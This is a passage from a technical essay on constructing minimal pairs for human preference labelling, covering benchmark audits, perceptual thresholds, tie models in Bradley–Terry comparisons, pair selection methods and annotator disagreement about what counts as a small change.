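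Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues (2021), in *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, audited this benchmark and three others. Four of the researchers checked a random sample of 100 pairs from *CrowS-Pairs* and found that only 3 per cent had none of the faults on their list. The highest share was 58 per cent, for Winogender, a small set of sentences in which researchers varied only a pronoun.

An editor then went through the same samples and counted each fault separately. These are some of the counts for *CrowS-Pairs*, with examples from the audit:

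| Fault | Pairs, out of about 100 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The change makes the sentence neither more nor less stereotypical | 33 | "Asian fathers" becomes "Indian fathers" in a sentence that calls them dictators |
| Unnatural wording | 30 | "little black Drew" becomes "little white Drew" |
| Several changes at once | 16 | "He is Asian and nerdy" becomes "She is white and outgoing" |
| The text names a group that usually goes unnamed | 11 | "gay man" becomes "straight man" |
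| One sentence makes little sense | 10 | Vince becomes "rich" instead of "poor", "so he had very little money" |
| The groups are not comparable | 8 | "an Italian" becomes "a spoiled brat" |
| A name stands in for a group | 7 | "Julius" becomes "Tom" |

A pair can have several faults, so the counts overlap. Blodgett and colleagues think the counts are probably too low, because an annotator can only record the faults that stand out.

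The 97 per cent figure covers more than off-target changes, because the full list also includes spelling mistakes and stereotypes that harm nobody. The closest counts of off-target changes are the 16 pairs with several changes and the 10 in which the two sentences differ in topic. Together they make up between 16 and 26 pairs in 100, depending on the overlap.

The most common fault was that the writer changed a word or two without changing how stereotypical the sentence was, which was the attribute under test. Two sentences can therefore differ by only a word or two and still not be a minimal pair. The sentence about Vince has the same problem as the longer steps. By definition, a rich person can't have very little money, so a writer who changes "poor" to "rich" must also change the rest of the sentence or leave it contradicting itself.

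The pair with Julius and Tom relies on readers to infer race from a name, but readers infer other things from names too. Dafoe and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment in which a welfare applicant had a name such as Emily or Latoya. When they added an assessment of the applicant as a worker, respondents' beliefs about applicants with different names became more alike. But their guesses about how poor the applicant's childhood had been, and whether the applicant would have another child, still differed by name.

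Some of the faults are easy to repair. *Dutch CrowS-Pairs* (2025) dropped "athletic" from a pair that contrasted an elderly man with a "young athletic man". It changed a pair in which women didn't know how to drive and men did, so that neither can drive. It also used "rich people" in a pair where the original had replaced "poor people" with "white people". Névéol and colleagues had already published a revised version of the original CrowS-Pairs in 2022, as *In-Depth Look at Word Filling Societal Bias Measures* (2023) notes.

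Other faults force the writer to choose between natural wording and a matching pair of sentences. For example, people rarely write "straight man", because they tend to mention sexuality only when it is not the one they expect, but if the writer leaves out "straight", the two sentences no longer match.

### Does everything else have to stay fixed?

A builder could object that this standard is too strict, and that a pair only needs to hold fixed whatever could affect the annotator's judgement. Dafoe and colleagues accept a version of this for surveys, where background beliefs have to match only if they may affect the answer. Their results also partly support it. People's beliefs about all ten background features shifted in the basic design, yet every design led to the same conclusion that Americans are less willing to use force against a democracy. But the researchers only knew that the shifts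 had not reversed the result because they had also run the more careful designs.

A builder can hold too much fixed. Softer steps make less noise, so insisting on equal noise would defeat the purpose of the request. Dafoe and colleagues warn that fixing the consequences of an attribute can introduce bias.

The reward model learns from the whole clip, including the parts that the annotator rightly ignored. That is how the reward model in Hwang and colleagues' experiment came to rely on the colour of the cubes.

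So an attribute that annotators ignore can differ within a pair, as long as it doesn't keep changing in the same direction as the named attribute. This works for attributes that merely tend to occur together. It works less well for attributes that depend on each other by definition, because

change in log speed = change in log step length + change in log step frequency

and this is true of the average over all the pairs as well as of each one. If steps get longer on average, speed and rhythm cannot both average out to no change.

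Builders could borrow the placebo test to find out what else people see changing. They would show annotators a pair meant to differ only in softness and ask which robot is faster, or which looks heavier. An even split would suggest that people saw no overall difference in that attribute. With 100 independent answers to a question, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way, so the test could detect an average shift like the one that Cho and colleagues measured but not one of 5 points. The test also covers only the attributes that builders think to ask about.

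## When a difference is too small to see

A placebo test looks for differences that shouldn't be in a pair. The person building the pair also has to check that people can see the intended difference. If a robot's second walk is softer than its first, but too slightly for anyone to notice, people will be guessing when they label the pair, however well everything else matches.

### Measuring the smallest visible change

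The just noticeable difference comes from psychophysics, the branch of psychology that relates physical quantities to what people perceive. To measure it for colour, an experimenter shows someone a light, gradually changes its colour and notes when the person detects a change. That point varies between trials, so the experimenter repeats the procedure and finds the size of change that people detect half the time. The same approach works for the loudness of a sound or the compression of a photograph.

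If the experimenter asks which of two lights is redder, people who see no difference can still guess. Someone who detects the difference half the time and guesses otherwise will answer correctly 75 per cent of the time. In the Bradley–Terry formula, two clips' scores have to differ by 1.1 points to produce that rate.

These experiments need a physical quantity that the experimenter can adjust in small steps while everything else stays the same. Seriousness isn't such a quantity. *Just Noticeable Differences in Visual Attributes* (Yu and Grauman, 2015) gives the example of sorting photographs of Barack Obama from least to most serious. Some pairs are easy to order, but in others the two faces look different yet equally serious. An experimenter can't make a real face 1 per cent more serious without changing something else about it, and a collection of photographs is unlikely to contain a neat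 series of steps.

Softness of movement is an intermediate case. In a simulator, a builder could lower the landing speed of a robot's foot in increments and record when viewers notice a difference. But the robot's pace or posture might change too, and viewers might be noticing that instead. The result would also be a threshold for landing speed, not for softness itself.

### Predicting which pairs people can order

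Yu and Grauman tried to predict from existing human comparisons whether people would see a difference in a new pair of images. In their earlier work on fine-grained comparisons of shoes, judges had reported no perceptible difference 40 per cent of the time. The software then used to compare attributes could not give that answer. It scored each image for the attribute and picked the one with the higher score, and two images almost never get identical scores.

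The team used photographs of shoes and faces. Five people had judged each pair, and the researchers used their answers to decide which pairs counted as "ordered" (people could see a difference) and which as "equal" (they could not):

| | Shoes | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes | 4, such as "pointy" and "sporty" | 10, such as "smiling" and "young" |
| Ordered | All five agreed, with high confidence | At least four gave the same answer, "more" or "less" |
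| Equal | Only three or four agreed, with medium confidence, on a pair already identified as subtle | At least four said "equal", or "more" and "less" got the same number of votes |
| Pairs kept | 4,778 of 12,000 | 5,543 of 10,000 |

By these rules, a pair on which four people say "more" and one says "less" counts as ordered if it shows faces but can count as equal if it shows shoes. The researchers discarded the remaining pairs to make the labels trustworthy. This probably removed many of the borderline cases that someone building minimal pairs most needs to judge.

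The obvious way to predict "equal" is to set one threshold for the whole collection and apply it to the difference between the two images' scores. Yu and Grauman suspected that the right threshold would vary, so they combined two kinds of evidence using Bayes' rule:

P(D | pair) ∝ P(score difference | D) × P(D)

Here D is 1 if people can see a difference and 0 if they can't. The first term on the right, the likelihood, is how common a score difference of this size is among the ordered pairs (for D = 1) or the equal pairs (for D = 0). The software estimates the second term, the prior, locally, by finding the training pairs whose images most resemble the new pair and counting how many of them people could order.

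For example, suppose a certain score difference is 1.5 times as common among equal pairs as among ordered ones. If people could order 8 of the 10 most similar pairs, the odds that they can order this one are (8/2)/1.5, or about 2.7 to 1, and the software predicts a visible difference. If people could order only 3 of the 10, the odds fall to about 0.3 to 1 and the software predicts "equal", although the score difference is the same.

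The team measured success with the F1 score, which combines the share of predictions that were right with the share of true cases found, and has a maximum of 100. On shoes, the local method scored 63.75 and a single global threshold scored 60.11. On faces, the scores were 74.02 and 63.52.

The gain on shoes, about 3.6 points, is not much larger than the standard deviation of the local method's score between test runs (3.0), and the global threshold did slightly better on two attributes, "comfort" in shoes and "young" in faces. The F1 score for faces is also less impressive because more than half of the face pairs were equal. If the score measures how well a method detects equal pairs, answering "equal" every time would give about 74. A fairer measure is how often a method rates a random equal pair as more likely to be equal than a random ordered pair. On faces, the local method did this 79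 per cent of the time and the global threshold 61 per cent. On shoes, the figures were 82 and 76 per cent.

These results suggest that the smallest visible difference varies across an attribute's range and between kinds of image. Colour vision is already known to vary in a similar way. MacAdam ellipses, the regions of a standard colour chart within which people cannot tell colours apart, differ markedly in size and direction. The evidence from shoes and faces is less direct, because a local method can also correct for errors in the software's scores. Yu and Grauman think both explanations probably contribute.

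A single step size may therefore not work everywhere. For many simple sensations, the just noticeable difference is roughly a fixed percentage of the starting level, which is known as Weber's law. If listeners needed a 10 per cent change in aibo's landing speed to hear a difference, the builder would have to slow the feet by about 0.04 metres per second in the ordinary walk but by only 0.01 in the quiet one. A fixed step of 0.02 would be inaudible in the first case and twice the necessary size in the second. The lower limit for a minimal pair, d_min, would therefore have to depend on the anchor.

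### What close pairs do to the labels

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, labels become less reliable as the difference between two clips shrinks. An annotator picks the higher-scoring clip 88 per cent of the time when the score gap is 2, but only 55 per cent of the time when it is 0.2.

Asking more people helps much less when the pair is close. If each of five annotators is right with probability p, independently of the others, the majority is right with probability

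p³(10 − 15p + 6p²)

This is 59 per cent for the close pair and 99 per cent for the wide pair. The close pair would need about 140 annotators for their majority to be as reliable as one annotator on the wide pair, and about 540 for it to reach 99 per cent.

Keeping only unanimous pairs doesn't solve the problem either. Five annotators would all agree on about 7 per cent of pairs with a gap of 0.2, and they would all be wrong on more than a quarter of those. With a gap of 2, at least one person would dissent on 47 per cent of pairs, so a split vote is weak evidence that a difference is invisible. This is a reason to be cautious about the shoe labels, although Yu and Grauman also took the workers' confidence into account.

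The calculation assumes that people make mistakes independently. But if the softer walk is also slower and most viewers mistake slowness for sadness or fatigue, they may all make the same error when asked which robot looks healthier. Adding voters would then only make the wrong answer look more certain.

### Letting people answer "equal"

Annotators who see no difference have to guess unless the question offers another answer. Agresti (1992) mentions designers comparing two fabrics to decide which is softer, and notes that Rao and Kupper extended the Bradley–Terry model in 1967 to allow "no preference". Their model adds a threshold, α. With d for the score of clip A minus the score of clip B:

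P(A chosen) = 1/(1 + exp(−(d − α)))

P(B chosen) = 1/(1 + exp(−(−d − α)))

P("equal") = 1 − P(A chosen) − P(B chosen)

Each clip must now lead the other by α to have a 50% chance of being chosen. When α is 0, nobody answers "equal" and the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry. *A Bayesian Look at the Rao-Kupper Model for Paired Comparisons* (Noor and Aslam, 2013) describes the threshold as a judge's inability to tell apart two items that differ.

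Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, assumed that people would call evenly matched items equal half the time, which makes α about 1.1. This is how the two example pairs would fare with that setting:

| Score gap | Right if forced to choose | Right, with "equal" allowed | "Equal" | Wrong, with "equal" allowed | Right among those who chose |
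|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 29% | 50% | 21% | 57% |
| 2 | 88% | 71% | 25% | 4% | 94% |

For the close pair, allowing "equal" removes half of the choices and barely improves the rest. The builder learns that the difference is hard to see, but still can't trust the remaining answers. In an alternative model, which Davidson proposed in 1970, the odds between the two clips stay the same when some people answer "equal", so those who still chose would be right 55 and 88 per cent of the time, as before. A builder could find out which model fits better by offering "equal" to only half of the annotators.

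The threshold also depends on the judges and on what they are comparing. Noor and Aslam fitted the model to an older experiment in which 43 of the 300 comparisons among five items were ties. Their estimate implies that people would call evenly matched items equal about 18 per cent of the time, far below the 50 per cent that Chen and colleagues assumed. A single value of α treats every part of the range alike, which is also the weakness of Yu and Grauman's global threshold. *Offline A/B Testing of Slate Recommendation Systems with LLMs* (2025) uses a generalised version of the model with several tie thresholds, but to rank recommendation systems rather than clips.

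#### What the extra answer adds

Forcing a choice makes differences look smaller than they are. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, worked out the size of this effect on the assumption that people who see a tie pick at random. If the Rao–Kupper model is true and θ = exp(α), a Bradley–Terry model fitted to forced choices learns the gap

d_learned = d + log[(2θ + (1 + θ²)exp(−d)) / (1 + θ² + 2θ exp(−d))]

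With α at 1.1, a true gap of 0.2 becomes 0.15 and a true gap of 2 becomes 1.6. The order of the clips stays the same, so this may not matter to someone who only wants to know which walk is softer. It matters more to a builder who uses the scores to decide how large a change is, because small gaps shrink by a larger percentage than large ones. Liu and colleagues found that language models trained with ties did better than those trained without, but other language models supplied the tie labels. They name the lack of human labels as their main limitation.

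Ties also provide examples of what "no difference" looks like. Chen and colleagues trained a translation model by direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on preferences without fitting a separate reward model. For each sentence, they generated 32 translations and scored them automatically. They used the best and worst as a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores as a tied pair.

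A model trained only on clear pairs recognised 87 per cent of new clear pairs but 33 per cent of new tied ones. It tended to assign a probability close to 1 to one of the tied translations being better. A version trained on both kinds with the Rao–Kupper formula recognised 75 per cent of clear pairs and 72 per cent of tied ones. Adding the tied pairs to ordinary training, with one translation labelled as the winner, made the translations worse, whereas the versions with a tie formula avoided this decline. *Reward Lightning* (2026) describes a similar problem in judging generated videos. The standard Bradley–Terry loss often gave tied pairs sizeable score gaps, and a loss that allowed for ties reduced those gaps towards zero.

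Yu and Grauman also used "equal" as an instruction. In a simulated search for shoes, users who could ask for something "equally sporty" as well as "more" or "less" sporty found the pair they had in mind in fewer rounds.

#### What an "equal" answer leaves unclear

An annotator might answer "equal" after looking carefully and finding no difference, or because a visible difference did not catch their attention. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) makes this point about data where most comparisons produce no answer in either direction. In such data, a missing answer indicates a lack of salience as much as similarity, so the classical tie models do not apply directly. An annotator in a hurry may also choose "equal" because it is the easiest button to press.

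"Skip" is even less informative, because it covers pairs that are too similar, pairs that are too different to compare and questions the annotator did not understand. Skipped pairs usually drop out of training, while "equal" pairs can stay in and push the two scores together. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) treats ties and abstentions as the same thing. That would be a mistake for anyone checking minimal pairs, because "I see no difference in softness" means the pair has failed the test of noticeability, while "I can't compare these" may mean too much else has changed.

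Offering either answer can also lose information. Someone who feels unsure may still be right slightly more often than chance, and over hundreds of forced choices that small advantage would show which clip people perceive as softer. Asking for a choice and then a confidence rating would keep both kinds of evidence, but it adds a second question.

### Choosing clips that people can tell apart

*S-EPOA* (Mu, Luan and colleagues, 2024), a paper on training simulated robots from preferences, compared people's choices between pairs of clips of movement tasks with the clips' true rewards. The closer the two clips were in true reward, the less often people chose the one with the higher reward.

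Some training software makes this worse by the way it chooses questions. It commonly fits several reward models and asks people about the pairs on which the models' predictions differ most. Suppose two models estimate a score gap as −0.5 and 0.5. Their predictions are 38 and 62 per cent, a difference of 24 points. If they estimate another gap as 3.5 and 4.5, the estimates are just as far apart, but the predictions are 97 and 99 per cent, a difference of only 2 points. When the models' errors are similar in size for all pairs, this method tends to select pairs that are nearly equal in reward, which are the hardest for people to judge.

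S-EPOA first trains the agent, without any reward, to move in distinct ways. It then favours pairs of clips showing ways of moving with different estimated rewards, while still giving weight to the models' disagreement. The team tested it with a program that answered at random when two clips came from attempts with similar total rewards. The share of pairs the program could tell apart rose from 24 to 46 per cent for a two-legged runner, but only from 36 to 38 per cent for a four-legged walker. Human labellers also found S-EPOA's pairs easier to distinguish than pairs chosen by three other methods.

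*CLARIFY* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from some of the same researchers, describes a method that works with a fixed collection of recordings. Software learns to place clips on a map, far apart if people could choose between them and close together if people skipped the pair. It then picks new pairs whose distance on the map suggests that people will be able to choose.

The researchers compared CLARIFY with a method based on disagreement, using human labels for a simulated two-legged walker. They ran each method three times with 100 questions per run:

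| | CLARIFY | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Questions people answered | 63% | 53% |
| Answers that matched the true reward | 87% | 67% |
| Average reward of the trained walker | 421 | 266 |

Out of 100 questions, CLARIFY produced roughly 55 correct labels and 8 wrong ones, while the other method produced about 36 correct and 18 wrong. In simulated tests, choosing pairs only by how clear they were likely to be cut the success rate from 78 to 61 per cent at turning a dial and from 68 to 49 per cent at sweeping an object into place. The researchers think this rule picked questions that were too similar.

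In both projects, the researchers did the labelling themselves. They knew the tasks, watched 1.5-second clips and followed written instructions on what to compare first, such as stability before speed. Hired annotators might find the same clips harder to compare. With only three runs per method, the exact size of CLARIFY's advantage is also uncertain.

These experiments define a small difference by total reward, so a small difference may still be easy to see. A fast, noisy walk and a slow, quiet one could earn the same reward. Two walks could also get across the room equally well but differ obviously in softness. As designed, CLARIFY avoids many of the close pairs that a builder might want. To adapt it, a builder would need to train the map on attribute comparisons, then look for the shortest distance at which people still answer reliably.

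### The difference people notice first

A visible change can go unmentioned because something else attracts more attention. In *Compare and Contrast*, Chen and Grauman (2018) showed people random pairs of shoes or faces with a list of ten attributes and asked which difference stood out most. Seven people judged each of 4,990 pairs of shoes and 1,463 pairs of faces.

At least three of the seven people chose the same attribute for 77 per cent of the shoe pairs and 87 per cent of the face pairs. Chen and Grauman describe this as a high level of agreement. Both figures are well above the roughly 25 per cent that random choices would produce, but three out of seven is not a majority. On average, the seven people named 3.8 different attributes per shoe pair and 3.3 per face pair.

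People did not always pick the attribute with the widest difference in strength as the one that stood out. For example, two pairs of faces could both differ in hair colour, but people might pick it as the main difference in only one pair. Unusual features and the absence of other differences also affected their choices. A model that used all the attributes in both images predicted these choices better than one that picked the widest difference, by at least 20 percentage points on shoes and 6 on faces.

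Very small changes are riskier when something else changes too. If a walking robot sets its feet down slightly more softly but also lifts one arm, viewers may notice only the arm. Mentioning softness in the question will direct their attention to the feet, but some may still take the arm movement as a sign of a gentler walk. A slight change can stand out when nothing else differs, so removing unintended changes may make the intended one easier to see without making it larger.

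A builder could check this by borrowing Chen and Grauman's question. Before telling annotators which attribute is supposed to differ, the builder would show them the pair and ask what stands out most. If most of them choose posture in a pair made for softness, the builder has found an off-target change. If their answers are scattered across the list, the intended change may be too small, or the annotators may have different words for it.

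## How people disagree about the largest change that is still minimal

A walk that differs from the anchor only in being noticeably softer can still make a poor minimal pair if it is far too soft. Experiments can measure the smallest change people can perceive, but the largest change that still counts as "a little softer" is a matter of judgement, and two careful builders may judge it differently. They may also disagree about how to measure the size of a change.

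### Three ways to measure a change

One editor might insert "not" before "safe" in the sentence "The robot is safe to use near children." Another might reword the sentence as "It is safe to use the robot near children", which means the same thing.

The simplest measure is edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one version into the other. Inserting "not" is one change. The rewording takes four, because the editor has to replace "The" with "It", delete "robot" and insert the two words "the robot" later. Translation Edit Rate, a measure from machine translation research, counts moving a phrase as a single change, so the rewording takes two.

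Another approach is to describe each version by a list of numbers, called features, and measure how far apart the lists are. The distance depends on which features are used. If each number counts how often a word occurs, both edits have a distance of 1, because one adds "not" and the other adds "it". If the only feature is whether the sentence calls the robot safe, only the edit that adds "not" has a distance above 0.

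A builder could also count how many attributes changed. If the list of attributes covers only meaning, "not" changes one and the rewording changes none.

| Measure | Inserting "not" | Rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Words inserted, deleted or replaced | 1 | 4 |
| The same, with a moved phrase as one change | 1 | 2 |
| Distance between word counts | 1 | 1 |
| Distance on "calls the robot safe" (0 or 1) | 1 | 0 |
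| Attributes of meaning altered | 1 | 0 |

The edit that reverses the meaning is therefore the smaller one by edit distance and the larger one by meaning.

The same problem occurs with behaviour clips. If a robot sets off half a second later, its position differs in nearly every frame, although it walks exactly the same way. If it waves while walking, only a few joint angles change, but most viewers would notice the wave first.

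Counting attributes comes closest to what a minimal pair requires, but people often disagree about the count. *Dancing Between Success and Failure* (2023) describes a study in which annotators marked the edits in simplified sentences. Their agreement on replacements that added information was 0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, because they disagreed about whether the new words added any information. Even the number of edits can be unclear. In *Grammatical Error Correction* (2022), Bryant, Qorib and colleagues point out that changing "has eating" to "was eaten" can count as one edit or two.

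### Correcting as little as possible

Much of the evidence on what people count as a minimal change comes from grammar correction, where researchers have long asked annotators for minimal edits. Minimal edits make a sentence grammatical with as few changes as possible, while fluency edits also make it sound natural. Bryant and colleagues give the example of a learner who wrote "I want explain to you some interesting part from my experience." A minimal correction is "I want to explain to you some interesting parts of my experience." A fluent correction replaces "explain to you" with "tell you about". The researchers say that the two types are very difficult to separate, partly because a fluent correction includes the minimal edits.

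In *Reassessing the Goals of Grammatical Error Correction*, Sakaguchi, Napoles and colleagues (2016) collected minimal edits and fluency edits for about 1,300 sentences from student essays. For minimal edits, they asked annotators to "make the smallest number of changes" that would make each sentence grammatical. For fluency edits, annotators could change whatever was necessary to make the sentence read as if a native speaker had written it. The expert annotators were three of the researchers, and the non-experts were crowdworkers who had passed a screening test. The table shows how often two people produced exactly the same correction, and how many changes separated their versions on average.

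| Instruction | Annotators | Identical corrections | Changes between versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Experts | 38.7% | 1.7 |
| Minimal | Non-experts | 21.8% | 2.9 |
| Fluency | Experts | 15.3% | 5.1 |
| Fluency | Non-experts | 5.9% | 10.0 |

In half the cases where two experts' minimal corrections were identical, both had left the sentence unchanged, so they made the same edit only about 19 per cent of the time. Experts changed about two things per sentence, which means two experts' minimal corrections were almost as far from each other as from the original.

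These figures overstate how much annotators disagree about size. One annotator may correct "this books" to "this book" and another to "these books", though each changes only one word. Bryant and Ng (2015), in *How Far are We from Fully Automatic High Quality Grammatical Error Correction?*, conclude that agreement statistics are less informative when a question can have several right answers.

Annotators also differ in how much they change. Bryant and Ng show how ten people handled the sentence "Social media has been playing a vital important role in our lives today." One left it alone, and another changed only the verb, to "is playing". Others changed the verb to "plays" and also either dropped "vital", dropped "important", or joined the two words with "and".

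The number of changes per sentence is a better guide to where people stop editing. Experts made about four changes per sentence and non-experts about seven under Sakaguchi and colleagues' fluency instruction, but both groups made about two under the minimal instruction. Asking for the smallest number of changes therefore brought the groups' averages together, although individuals could still differ on the same sentence.

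A vaguer request for restraint may work less well. Napoles, Sakaguchi and Tetreault (2017), in *JFLEG*, asked crowdworkers to make sentences sound natural but told them their edits "must be conservative". Four people corrected each sentence. On average, a correction differed from the original by 13 characters and from another person's correction by 15. For 36 per cent of sentences, at least two of the four produced the same correction.

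Editors seem to disagree more about whether to change something than about how. In *Towards Automated Document Revision* (2022), three professional editors independently revised 64 academic papers. Their agreement was about 0.3 on where to make a change, but about 0.8 on what to write when they had corrected the same words. The editors were revising whole papers, so people told to make minimal edits might agree more about where to make changes.

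Some of this disagreement may come from lasting differences between individuals. For *UA-GEC* (2021), a collection of corrected Ukrainian texts, two annotators checked each other's finished work. Annotator B left 64 per cent of A's sentences unchanged, while A left 75 per cent of B's. B may have a lower threshold for changing a sentence, or A may miss more errors. Studies found larger gaps between annotators in English (37 and 59 per cent of sentences unchanged) and Russian (69 and 91 per cent).

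Translation research has a similar problem. In HTER, a common test of machine translation, a person corrects the output with as few changes as possible and researchers count the changes. A translator who fixes only mistranslations will give the software a better score than one who also replaces stilted phrases, even if both believe they made only necessary changes.

Keeping changes small can also make a text worse. When Sakaguchi and colleagues asked crowdworkers to rank different versions of 300 sentences, they ranked the fluent corrections clearly above the minimal ones. In a preference comparison, if a builder makes a reply more formal by swapping one word and the result sounds awkward, annotators may reject it for the awkwardness, and the reward model may learn to score formal replies lower.

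### The smallest change a person would make

People also make larger changes than software does when both try to change as little as possible. Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, using handwritten digits that an image classifier had misread. A counterfactual explanation is an altered version of the image that the classifier would read correctly, such as a 5 redrawn so that the classifier no longer mistakes it for a 3.

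Software usually looks for an altered image I′ that stays close to the original I. One standard method minimises

(b(I′) − p)² + λ Σ|I − I′|

where b(I′) is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct digit and p is the probability the method is aiming for. The sum adds up the changes in all the pixels, and λ sets how heavily the method penalises them.

Delaney and colleagues gave 42 computer science students the same task, with a simple drawing tool and 50 misread digits. They told half of the students to make "the smallest possible changes needed" and gave the other half no limit. The first group made smaller edits, but these were still larger than those of the standard method and two others that favour small changes. A fourth method, which generates a new image, often changed more than people did.

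People tended to redraw the digit as a typical example of its kind. In a small pilot with sketches, the classifier had mistaken a helicopter for a mushroom. Participants added rotor blades, whereas the software changed a few pixels imperceptibly. Delaney and colleagues conclude that people look for the smallest difference in meaning rather than in pixels.

The drawing tool probably accounts for some of the gap, because a pen and eraser can't spread a faint change across many pixels. On the other hand, the main comparison used the average of all the students' drawings for each digit. This average can't be further from the original than the individual drawings are on average, so averaging may have made the human edits look smaller than they were.

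Software that builds minimal pairs by minimising pixel changes can produce pairs that nobody can tell apart. A person asked to animate a slightly softer walk might instead change too much, by drawing a typical soft walk with bent knees and a lowered head.

### Defining "slightly" by preference

A builder could ask whether a change affects a choice, instead of measuring the change's size. In *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?*, Huang, Song and Chen (October 2026) used a definition of this kind to audit AI models that rate edited images, such as a photograph from which software has removed a car on request. They tested whether irrelevant additions, such as a watermark or a sticker in the corner, would alter the ratings of 1,196 edited images.

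The researchers first had to show that these additions left the requested edit intact. Pixel and feature similarity measure how much an image has changed but not whether it still meets the request, so the team used human annotators. Annotators saw 30 examples of each of ten visual additions, with the images before and after side by side, and judged whether the addition had changed how well the editing task was completed. They answered "No", "Slightly" or "Yes", and only "Yes" counted as a failure. In one set of 180 items, the instructions defined "Slightly" as "changed, but not enough to change which of two edits I would prefer".

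That set included 30 control images that the team had only re-saved, and the annotators did not know which ones they were. A second person independently labelled 60 of the items and agreed with the first on 59 (98.3 per cent). Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.893.

Agreement was high, but few of the items were hard to judge. The two figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 84 per cent agreement, which would happen if about 55 of the 60 items got the same answer, presumably "No". Only about five items can have tested where the annotators drew the line. Both annotators also knew the study's hypothesis.

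The definition of failure affected the result for one of the additions, an enlarged copy of the edited area that covered a corner of the image. Annotators answered "Yes" for 2 of the 30 examples and "Slightly" for another 9. If only "Yes" counts as a failure, the enlarged copy was not significantly worse than the controls, which had no failures, but it was significantly worse if "Slightly" also counts. Huang and colleagues treated it as a borderline case and left it out of their totals.

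#### Does this definition work for minimal pairs?

The definition has the advantage that the permitted size of a change depends on what matters to people. For example, a large change in the floor's colour can count as minimal, while a small limp may not if it would put viewers off.

But whether a change alters a preference depends on the alternative. Suppose we could score how much an annotator likes each option, and an edit scores 0.1 points higher than the alternative. A change that lowers the edit's score by 0.2 points reverses the preference. If the edit leads by 2 points, even a change that lowers its score by 1.9 would count as slight. Huang and colleagues did not specify an alternative in their instructions, so annotators had to imagine their own. The researchers also told annotators to choose "Slightly" whenever they were unsure, so that answer covers both small changes and doubtful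 cases.

Preferences can also shift for irrelevant reasons. When the AI judges in the same audit compared pairs of edits, swapping the order of the two images reversed 60.9 per cent of one judge's decisions. Human annotators may be more consistent, but a builder would need to check this before using their preferences to define a small change.

A more serious problem is that the definition becomes circular when the pairs are meant to show what people prefer. Huang and colleagues avoided this because they wanted to confirm that the additions didn't matter. Suppose instead that a builder wants to know whether an owner likes softer steps, and accepts a softer clip only if the change would not affect the owner's choice. To apply this rule, the builder must already know how much the owner cares about softness. If the builder judges correctly, they will accept only pairs in which softness makes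 little difference, and will learn little from the owner's answers. If the builder guesses from personal taste, that taste will determine which pairs the owner sees.

The idea works better for off-target changes in an attribute comparison. If a robot stoops a little more in the softer clip, the builder can show some people the pair with the stoop and others the same pair without it. If the same share of each group picks the intended clip as softer, the stoop probably hasn't affected the labels. This test doesn't depend on whether people like softness. But the reward model could still learn to reward stooping if the softer robot stoops in every pair.

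### When two builders set different limits

Disagreement about the upper limit can produce contradictory labels even if everyone sees the clips accurately. Suppose softness runs from 0 to 1 and the anchor is at 0.40. Builder A considers an increase of 0.05 to 0.10 minimal, while builder B's range is 0.10 to 0.20. Two clips are available:

| Clip | Increase | Builder A | Builder B |
|---|---|---|---|
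| 0.48 | 0.08 | Accepts | Rejects as too small |
| 0.55 | 0.15 | Rejects as too large | Accepts |

Builder A therefore ranks 0.48 above 0.55 as an answer to "a little softer", and builder B ranks them the other way round, though both would agree that 0.55 is the softer clip.

If the training data contains n_A comparisons labelled by A and n_B by B, the Bradley–Terry model fits them best with a score gap of

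R(0.48) − R(0.55) = log(n_A/n_B)

If the builders supply equal numbers of comparisons, the gap is 0 and the model scores the two clips equally. It would do the same if every builder thought the clips were equally good, so its scores don't show that each builder considers one of them wrong. If A supplies 70 per cent of the comparisons, the gap is 0.85 in favour of the smaller change, so what the robot learns to treat as "a little" depends on who did more of the labelling.

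RBA-Local, which scores a builder's chosen clip above randomly drawn ones, would not give an exact tie in this case. Suppose each builder supplies the same number of pairs and spreads them evenly over the range they accept. Builder A's range is half as wide, so each clip in it is a target twice as often. The model would then score 0.48 about 0.7 points above 0.55, only because A is less tolerant.

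#### Why more votes don't help

More labels can correct random error, because independent mistakes tend to cancel out. But if half of all builders share A's limit and half share B's, more labels will only show more precisely that opinion is evenly split.

A single round of votes can't distinguish these situations, but repeating the question can. Here are two ways in which ten answers from each builder could produce the same total:

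| | A chooses 0.48 | B chooses 0.48 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are unsure | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 10 of 20 |
| They have different limits | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 10 of 20 |

The variance of the answers in the second row, scored as 1 or 0, splits into two parts:

0.25 = 0.09 + 0.16

The 0.09 comes from each builder's own inconsistency, and the 0.16 comes from the difference between the builders. Asking the same two builders again averages out their inconsistency but leaves the difference between them.

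Once a team knows its builders differ, it can record who made each pair and give this to the reward model as an extra input. The model could then learn both versions of "a little", but someone would have to choose which version each owner gets. The team could also settle on a change of exactly 0.10, the only size both builders accept. Real builders are unlikely to know their own limits this precisely, and may have no limit in common.

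### Can instructions and training settle the matter?

Perhaps the two builders only needed clearer instructions, since instructions do affect how much people change. The experts in Sakaguchi and colleagues' study made about half as many changes when told to make as few as possible, and the students in Delaney and colleagues' study also made smaller edits when told to.

More detailed instructions can specify what to leave alone. *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (2026) includes rules that require a language model correcting grammar to fix clear errors with the smallest possible edit, make no stylistic changes, and return correct sentences unchanged. *Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction* (2025) describes checking corrections by having people label them "essential", "optional", "erroneous" or "not assessable". A correction is optional if the original was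 also acceptable. A builder could use similar labels to separate the differences that make a walk softer from those that merely accompany them.

Neither set of rules specifies how large a change in softness can be. Examples may convey this limit better than words. A builder could show annotators a series of clips in which the steps get steadily softer, and mark where "a little softer" ends.

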